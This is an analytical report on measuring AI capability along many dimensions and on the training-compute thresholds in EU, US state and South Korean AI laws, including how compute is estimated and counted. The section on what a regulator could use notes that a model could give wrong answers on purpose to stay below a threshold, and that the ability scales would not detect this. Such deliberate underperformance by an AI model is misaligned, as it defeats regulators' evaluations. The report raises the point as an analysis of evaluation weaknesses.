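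The designer of a set of tests can use depth to find which ones give unusual results, but not to decide what to do about them. A virology test among seven tests of office work might have low depth, but it could be the only test that matters for a law about biological weapons.

### Giving more weight to the worst results

Stochastic dominance can also account for how bad a system's worst outputs are, which an average can hide. Suppose one model scores 50 on every answer, while another scores 20 on half its answers and 80 on the rest. Both average 50. Neither has first-order dominance, which would require scoring at least as high as the other at every percentile. But the steady model has second-order dominance, which requires the average of its worst 1% of answers, its worst 2%, and so on up to 100%, to be at least as high as the other model's. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes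 risk would choose the steady model.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used stochastic dominance to compare language models on 5,000 samples. They first combined eight automatic measures into one number per answer, so their method does involve weighting. Then, for each pair of models, they calculated a violation ratio, the share of the total squared gap between the two models' curves that lies where the second model is ahead. The ratio is 0 if the first model dominates the second, and 1 if the second dominates the first. Relative stochastic dominance ranks the models by their average violation ratio against all the others, lowest first.

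The model Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by all the other methods. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates are risky because they don't measure how badly a model can fail.

Unlike the other methods here, relative stochastic dominance always gives a full ranking, and as a result it has the familiar fault that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model K scores 30 on half its answers and 90 on the rest, while model L scores 50 on half and 65 on the rest. Under first-order dominance, K's violation ratio is 0.39 and L's is 0.61, so K ranks first because its ratio is lower. Adding model M, which scores 50 and 60 and is never better than L, changes K's average ratio to 0.35 and L's to 0.30, so L now ranks first.

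### When the answer is a long list

The main drawback of leaving pairs undecided is that a regulator may get a long, unordered list of undominated systems. With ten independent abilities, for example, the list would include nearly all of 100 systems. The main use of Jansen and colleagues' method is to check whether a new system could improve on existing ones. They say it is not primarily meant to find the best system.

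Even a short list would be a poor guide to which systems a law should cover. If a developer released a system that was better than X at everything, X would drop off the list without becoming any safer.

Rua and colleagues sort models into levels that resemble a ranking. Level 1 contains the undominated models, level 2 contains those that only level 1 models dominate, and so on. In the example with four systems, W and X would be on level 1, Y on level 2 and Z on level 3. But W does not dominate Z, so reading the levels as a ranking would put W above Z even though the evidence doesn't show which is more capable.

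A defender of these methods can reply that the undecided pairs show where a value judgement is needed, and often how large the trade-off is. W and X are incomparable because W scored 30 more points in total, while X received one "good" where W received a "fair". Choosing between them depends on whether raising one rating from fair to good is worth more than 30 points. A legislator who thinks it is worth 40 points and another who thinks it is worth 100 would both rank X above W.

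## Which multi-dimensional measures have been proposed, and what does each give up?

Comparing AI systems without weighting the dimensions still requires someone to choose which dimensions to include. Since 2023, several research groups and one international organisation have proposed lists of dimensions. Most start with a separate score for each dimension, but some then combine those scores into a single number.

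### Rating questions and models on the same scales

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how hard the questions are. To separate difficulty from ability, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) first rates the questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two record how unusual a question is and how long it takes, since either can make a question harder without requiring more ability.

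Each scale starts at 0, for questions that don't need the ability, and ends with a category for level 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. A puzzle about a girl who doesn't know somebody has moved her marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

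The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, its instructions described every level and gave three example questions per level. It reasoned step by step, then chose a whole number from 0 to 5. Five of the study's authors checked a sample of 900 ratings. Their average agreement with each other was 0.83, and GPT-4o's average agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

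A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it should get half the questions right. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions where no other scale has a higher rating, and fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

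Questions and models are scored on the same scales, which helps explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems that typically require level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, but 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that require levels around 4 and 5, respectively.

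Zhou and colleagues also trained a program for each of 15 models to predict which questions that model would get right, using only the questions' ratings. They measured each program's accuracy as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Program using the ratings | Fine-tuned language model reading the question |
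|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar questions, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a model with new work. But prediction accuracy fell further for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, it dropped from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The program also learns from each model's individual answers rather than its 18 ability scores, so these results are better evidence for the question ratings than for the ability profiles.

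The profiles suggest that many models are incomparable. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and at understanding other minds. Llama 3.1 405B, a large non-reasoning model, answered 68% of all the questions correctly, and a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters answered 70%. The pattern suggests that Llama knows more and the smaller model reasons better. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* likewise reports that newer models are usually better than older ones, but not on every ability.

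The scales are imprecise at the top because the set has few good questions at level 5 or above, and o1, a model from 2024, already got 84% of the whole set right. Abilities above 5 are extrapolated and depend partly on the curve's built-in assumption that every model fails at level 20. The current scales could therefore do little to rank today's leading models. They also cover only text, and a single scale for the natural sciences combines biology with physics and astronomy.

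### Comparing AI with people

Other measures rate how close AI has come to human ability. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. The nine indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including metacognition, or awareness of one's own thought), memory (including knowledge and learning), vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from what AI could do long ago (level 1) to everything people can do in that area (level 5).

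The OECD asks an expert group to set the ratings by considering the most advanced systems of every kind, from language models to robots. The language rating can therefore come from a chatbot and the manipulation rating from a robot arm. The ratings show governments how far the field has come, but together the nine don't describe any real system, so governments can't use them to rank one developer's model against another's. The higher levels also depend heavily on the experts' judgement because good tests for them often don't exist, as the OECD acknowledges.

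In a later paper, the OECD compares the nine ratings with the abilities each occupation requires and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" for each one. A small gap means that AI is close to having those abilities. This reduces the nine dimensions to a single number again, but a separate one for each occupation.

"Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, has only two dimensions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. One dimension is performance and the other is generality, which is either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the performance levels:

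| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | No AI |
| 1, Emerging | Comparable to an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system has to reach a given performance level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework rates AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, and the chatbots of around 2024 as general but only Emerging. They are incomparable because AlphaGo has the higher performance level and the chatbots are more general.

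The grid is easy to understand, but a cell doesn't show which tasks a system is good at. Two systems in the general Expert cell could differ greatly in biology, and a system that exceeded the 90th percentile on most tasks could still fail at the one a legislator cares about. Placing a system also requires results from skilled adults on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, argues that existing measures lack robust comparisons with people and miss parts of human cognition, and proposes a longer list of mental abilities in response.

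### From ten domains back to one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the breadth and depth of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

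| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, with a higher score in seven domains and the same score in three, so we can rank it ahead without choosing weights. But the claim that it is 57% of the way to AGI depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage had half the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%.

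Critics object that equal weights let a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage would get nine points across the two abilities. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection.

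The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would prevent this, but it is zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie at zero because neither can store long-term memories, even though GPT-5 dominates GPT-4.

Another approach defines levels by a minimum score on every dimension. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by the worst result within it and sets a threshold for each family at each level. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), the minimum for autonomy rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.9 over three successive levels, and the minimum for generality rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9. A system with 0.95 for autonomy and 0.4 for generality could reach only the first of these levels. Minimums prevent a high score on one dimension from making up for a low score on another, but they also prevent a dangerous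 specialized system from ever reaching a high level.

The ten-domain score has a ceiling as well, because it measures AI against what well-educated people can usually do. GPT-5 already has all ten points in mathematics, so a later model that is better at mathematics can't score higher there. The ceiling makes sense for deciding whether an AI has reached a human level, but lawmakers concerned with safety may care most about abilities far above that level.

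The score is also less standardised than readers might expect of a percentage, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task to test but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a system by hand and add the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two assessors could choose different tests and get different totals.

### How much an agent can do unsupervised

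An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, often with tools such as a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without human direction. The levels follow those that engineers use for self-driving cars.
- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its environment, and how much that environment matters.
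- Goal complexity ranges from one simple goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order.
- Generality ranges from a single task to the full set of human cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use levels because they consider the division into narrow and general too crude.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, notes that Morris and colleagues look at how well a system performs across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and variety of tasks it has mastered.

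They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude dominates AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs are incomparable. Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, since it drives a real car without a human driver, but it can only drive.

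Efficacy already combines two dimensions, the degree of control and the type of environment, so an agent with complete control of a simulated world gets level 3, the same as an agent with limited control in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the balance between simulated and physical settings may need adjusting for particular uses. They assigned the levels in advance by rough judgement, not from test results, so another assessor could reasonably disagree by a level. With only six levels, a one-level difference could change which systems dominate which.

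A profile also describes a system in a particular setting, so the profile can change without further training. For example, a model released without tools would have a low efficacy level, but customers could then connect it to their email or bank accounts. A regulator would have to decide whether to classify the model as sold or as used.

In return, the profile covers things that ability tests leave out. One company might use a model to suggest trades to a human adviser, while another lets the same model make the trades. The model's knowledge of finance is the same, but the second company has given it much more power to cause losses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest matching precautions to an agent's properties, so that a highly autonomous agent gets continuous monitoring while one with very little autonomy may need only periodic review.

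### What a regulator could use

The measures differ in how practical they would be for a law.

| Measure | Dimensions | Cost of measuring | Known before training? | Room for manipulation | Could a legal line use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 | Moderate: thousands of questions per model, but the questions need rating only once | No | Training on public questions, or making a model fail on purpose | Yes, but no scale isolates a dangerous skill |
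| OECD indicators | 9 | High: a standing group of experts | No | Little for a single developer | Not for individual systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10, combined into 1 | High: many kinds of test, partly by hand | No | Choice of tests | Yes, but not above the level of a well-educated adult |
| Morris and colleagues | 2 | High: needs results from skilled adults on many tasks | No | Choice of tasks and of people to compare with | Yes, but a cell doesn't show which abilities a system has |
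| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4 | Low: judgement based on design and use | Partly, from planned tools and permissions | Leaving out tools that customers add later | Yes, if the regulator reassesses systems when they change |

The main practical advantage of training compute is that it gives a full answer before training, which none of the five measures does. Developers could forecast some scores from smaller models. Zhou and colleagues found that abilities tend to rise with the number of parameters, although in two families the gains between the two largest models were small. But a forecast would be easy to dispute, and reasoning models improved on some abilities for reasons other than size.

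Developers usually want high benchmark scores, and the scale for unusual questions helps to detect models that have memorised common ones. But if a law set a threshold, a developer trying to stay below it would want low scores, and the scale would not reveal a model that was deliberately giving wrong answers.

### The price of another dimension

Adding a dimension can reveal a difference that an average would hide, but it usually leaves fewer pairs of systems comparable. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between every two dimensions, 63% of pairs would be comparable with four dimensions, 48% with nine and 38% with 18. Most of the loss comes from the first few dimensions, because the pairs that a later dimension would make incomparable are often incomparable already.

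Coarse levels make some systems comparable by creating ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates AlphaGo partly because both have level 3 for autonomy. If a finer scale put AlphaGo slightly ahead, the two would be incomparable. Ability scores like those of Zhou and colleagues can take any value, so a lead of 0.01 on one of 18 scales can prevent dominance, even if it is only noise. A regulator could treat small gaps as ties, but somebody would have to decide what counts as small.

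Each dimension also needs enough questions at each level, so detailed profiles require large test sets. In a 2025 preprint of their study, Zhou and colleagues report that a smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same profiles for the 15 models, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of their scales to choose smaller test sets. Test sets can shrink most when many questions make similar demands. A rare but dangerous skill might appear in only a few questions, which a smaller set could easily omit.

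### Who chooses the dimensions

Researchers choose the dimensions, and even those who start from the same work in psychology choose differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give a fifth of their total score to working memory and processing speed. Zhou and colleagues leave both out because they think these reveal little about AI.

The measures also differ on whether to count physical ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an influential version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and notes that the ten-domain definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A chatbot with full marks in every cognitive domain but none in sensing and movement would score 50%.

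*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines competing definitions of AGI, points out that the ten domains come from an established theory in psychology. This offers some protection against convenient choices, because nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing which tests a favoured system fails. But the theory does not determine how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight the domains or who certifies the result.

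Splitting one ability into two can change the total score as much as changing the weights. The list of 16 treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two of their ten domains. If they averaged the two into one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

Overlapping domains have a similar effect. A model that cannot process images loses points in visual processing and also in two other domains, for visual working memory and for remembering films, so vision counts for more than its official 10%. Like duplicate benchmarks, overlap matters less for dominance.

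The 18 scales also overlap. Across the rated questions, demands for learning and abstraction correlated above 0.8 with two other scales. The preprint reported that six of the scales, or eleven broader ones, predicted success about as well as the full set. The 2026 version reports that none of the smaller sets tested came close to the full set in predicting or explaining results. The added requirement to explain results may account for part of the difference, but how many scales prediction alone requires is still unclear.

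Zhou and colleagues defend keeping correlated scales separate. They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require one but not the other, even if today's models tend to be either good at both or bad at both. For example, reasoning scales might have done little to distinguish models before 2025, but they became more informative once developers began training models to reason at length. Someone who had merged those scales with others to save money would have missed the change.

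The more serious problem for a safety law is that none of these five lists has a separate dimension for designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks, because their creators set out to describe general abilities, human-level intelligence or agency. Zhou and colleagues intend others to add scales to their list, including some for safety, but whoever adds one for designing pathogens will have to decide which tasks belong at each level and how to test them without spreading dangerous knowledge.

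## Which single numbers do laws use, and how are they counted?

Laws on advanced AI mostly avoid choosing among dimensions of capability by basing their main threshold on training compute. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses 10<sup>23</sup> to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all.

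| Rule | Line | Legal effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The EU presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | In force |
| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Guidance, not binding |
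| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The model is a "frontier model". Its developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
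| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Can bring duties to identify and reduce risks | In force |
| Great American AI Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Would create a federal definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft in the US House |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

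The three states' laws include the threshold in their definition of a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold is covered even if it shows that the model is harmless, although all three laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

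New York's law originally had two more provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applied only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million, and it covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's answers. The March 2026 amendment removed both provisions, so a distilled model now has to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations by itself.

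The EU's threshold is easier to contest. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that crosses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can rebut this presumption, for example with test results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence, and must meet its duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

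The 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold is the least binding. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

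### Where the 10<sup>26</sup> line came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and set a temporary threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the Secretary did so. No model on the market exceeded that threshold at the time.

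The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This accounted for specialist models that might be dangerous in biology despite being small and having few other abilities. None of the later rules in the table has a separate threshold of this kind.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by a Washington think tank, finds that the order's main figure is still the reference point for most state bills. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that the figure has no strong technical basis. The choice of a round power of ten supports this view, since nothing in particular changes in a model between 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>.

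According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would set thresholds for spending rather than operations, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on computing for their models over the previous 12 months. These figures would be easy to find in a company's accounts, but the same budget buys more computing each year as chips improve.

### Estimating a model's training compute

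A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design. For each token of training data, the computer multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

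Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is more than twice the EU's threshold but about a quarter of the American one. The same model would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips:

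C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum it achieves. One of the European Commission's examples uses a chip with a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes it achieves half of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over two days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 23 days. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more chips than that, so its training run could have passed both thresholds quickly.

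The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore acceptably report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when it had actually used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip uses high-precision numbers or low-precision ones, which it can process faster.

### Which later training counts

After pre-training, a long run on a large body of text, developers now fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run.

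All three state laws count the training compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The EU counts these too, and the Commission's guidelines give much more detail about what else counts.

| Computation | EU's 10<sup>25</sup> line | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
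| Generating private artificial training data | Counts, even for data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating artificial data that is publicly available | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

How compute is counted can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning and 10<sup>25</sup> to generate private training data. By the EU's method, the total is 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois can be read as either including or excluding the compute used to generate data. If they exclude it, the total is 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the model is not a frontier model in those states.

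The count is narrower for the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to adjusting the parameters.

A model can also cross a threshold after its release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute total grows with each update. A provider that expects to stay below 10<sup>25</sup> must keep checking the total, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

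In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

The one-third limit gives odd results for large models. Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another company modifies it with 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is a quarter of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider of the modified model. If it had used the same amount to train a new general-purpose model from scratch, the EU would presume that the new model posed systemic risk. If the company did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, its limit would fall to a third of 10<sup>25</sup>,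 and the same modification would exceed it.

A company that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model may end up with a frontier model, since the original training counts towards the model's total computing power. But California's and New York's laws define a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that adds only a little training appears to fall outside the definition. Illinois's wording differs slightly but seems to have the same result.

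All these totals exclude inference compute, the operations a model uses to answer its users. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 accounts for it, and the state definitions don't mention it either. Raising a model's effort setting can therefore improve its scores but cannot move it across a legal threshold.

### Why parameter counts became ambiguous

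Two of these rules also refer to the number of parameters. Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use" models as having at least "tens of billions" of parameters, among other conditions. A recital of the EU's AI Act, a non-binding explanatory passage, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose.

A parameter count is easy to check if the developer publishes the model, but it doesn't reflect how much the model was trained. The Commission's guidelines give estimates for several small models without naming them.

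| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Image model B | 1 billion | Estimated from chip use | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Language model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Language model H | 1 billion | Estimated from chip use | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Models B and H have the same number of parameters, but training H took more than six times as much compute. Model A has six times as many parameters as C, but training A took little more than half as much compute because C was trained on far more text. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover A but not C, while a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cover C but not A.

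The Commission used these examples to turn the recital's billion parameters into a compute figure. It first proposed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, but raised this tenfold in the final version. Its earlier examples included several models that universities and non-profit groups trained for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. It prefers compute because one number reflects both model size and the amount of data.

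Sparse models made the parameter count ambiguous because they use only some of their parameters for each token. For example, a dense model and a sparse model could each have 300 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, but the sparse one might use only 9 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
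| Dense | 300 billion | 300 billion | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Sparse | 300 billion | 9 billion | 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The dense model took 33 times as much compute as the sparse one, and only it exceeds the EU's threshold. Whether the sparse model has "tens of billions" of parameters depends on whether we count all of them or only those in use. Both counts are useful, since the total determines how much memory the model needs and the number in use determines how much arithmetic it performs.

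The same ambiguity can cause errors in compute estimates. The Commission gives the formula 6 × P × D for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters. A provider that applied it unchanged to the sparse model would report 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

### How many models are over the lines

Lower thresholds cover more models, and the differences are large. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen models between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and only three above 10<sup>26</sup>: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

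The count of three is probably too low, because Epoch AI can identify a model as above a threshold only if it can estimate the model's compute, and developers often don't publish enough information to do so. State officials have the same problem unless developers give them the figures.

The Center for Data Innovation reports an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first figure looks high given the low count from May 2026, but the number of such models will almost certainly rise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. In February 2025, 16 months after the executive order, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10<sup>26</sup>.

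The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold intended for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. This is a problem if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models of the day. It matters less if the law is meant to cover every model above some level of danger, since a model does not become safer when more capable ones appear.

### Who can move the lines

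Lawmakers have reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. As training compute grows, the threshold has to rise to keep covering only frontier models. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better methods have the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months. If that rate held, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in late 2023 would need only about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

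The Commission has the strongest power to respond. Article 51 instructs it to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by "delegated act", without a new law. It has been slow to use this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10<sup>25</sup>. The 10<sup>23</sup> figure would be even easier to change, because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

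South Korea's law leaves the figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to parliament. In the American states, officials can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it. New York's first report with recommended updates is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029.

California's Department of Technology must make recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law requires it to consider whether developers could apply a new definition before training begins, how simple the definition would be, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The first two considerations favour keeping a compute threshold, while the third favours tests that outsiders can repeat.

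## Does training compute put models in the right order?

The laws that set a threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be easy to defend if every model above it were more dangerous than every model below it. The argument for expecting roughly this is that more training compute should make a model better at predicting text, better prediction should make it more capable, and more capability should make it more dangerous. The first of these steps has the most evidence.

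### The case for compute

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and data, and researchers call the formulas that describe this "scaling laws". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to several hundred models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/P<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

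P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The loss can't fall below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and data, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69.

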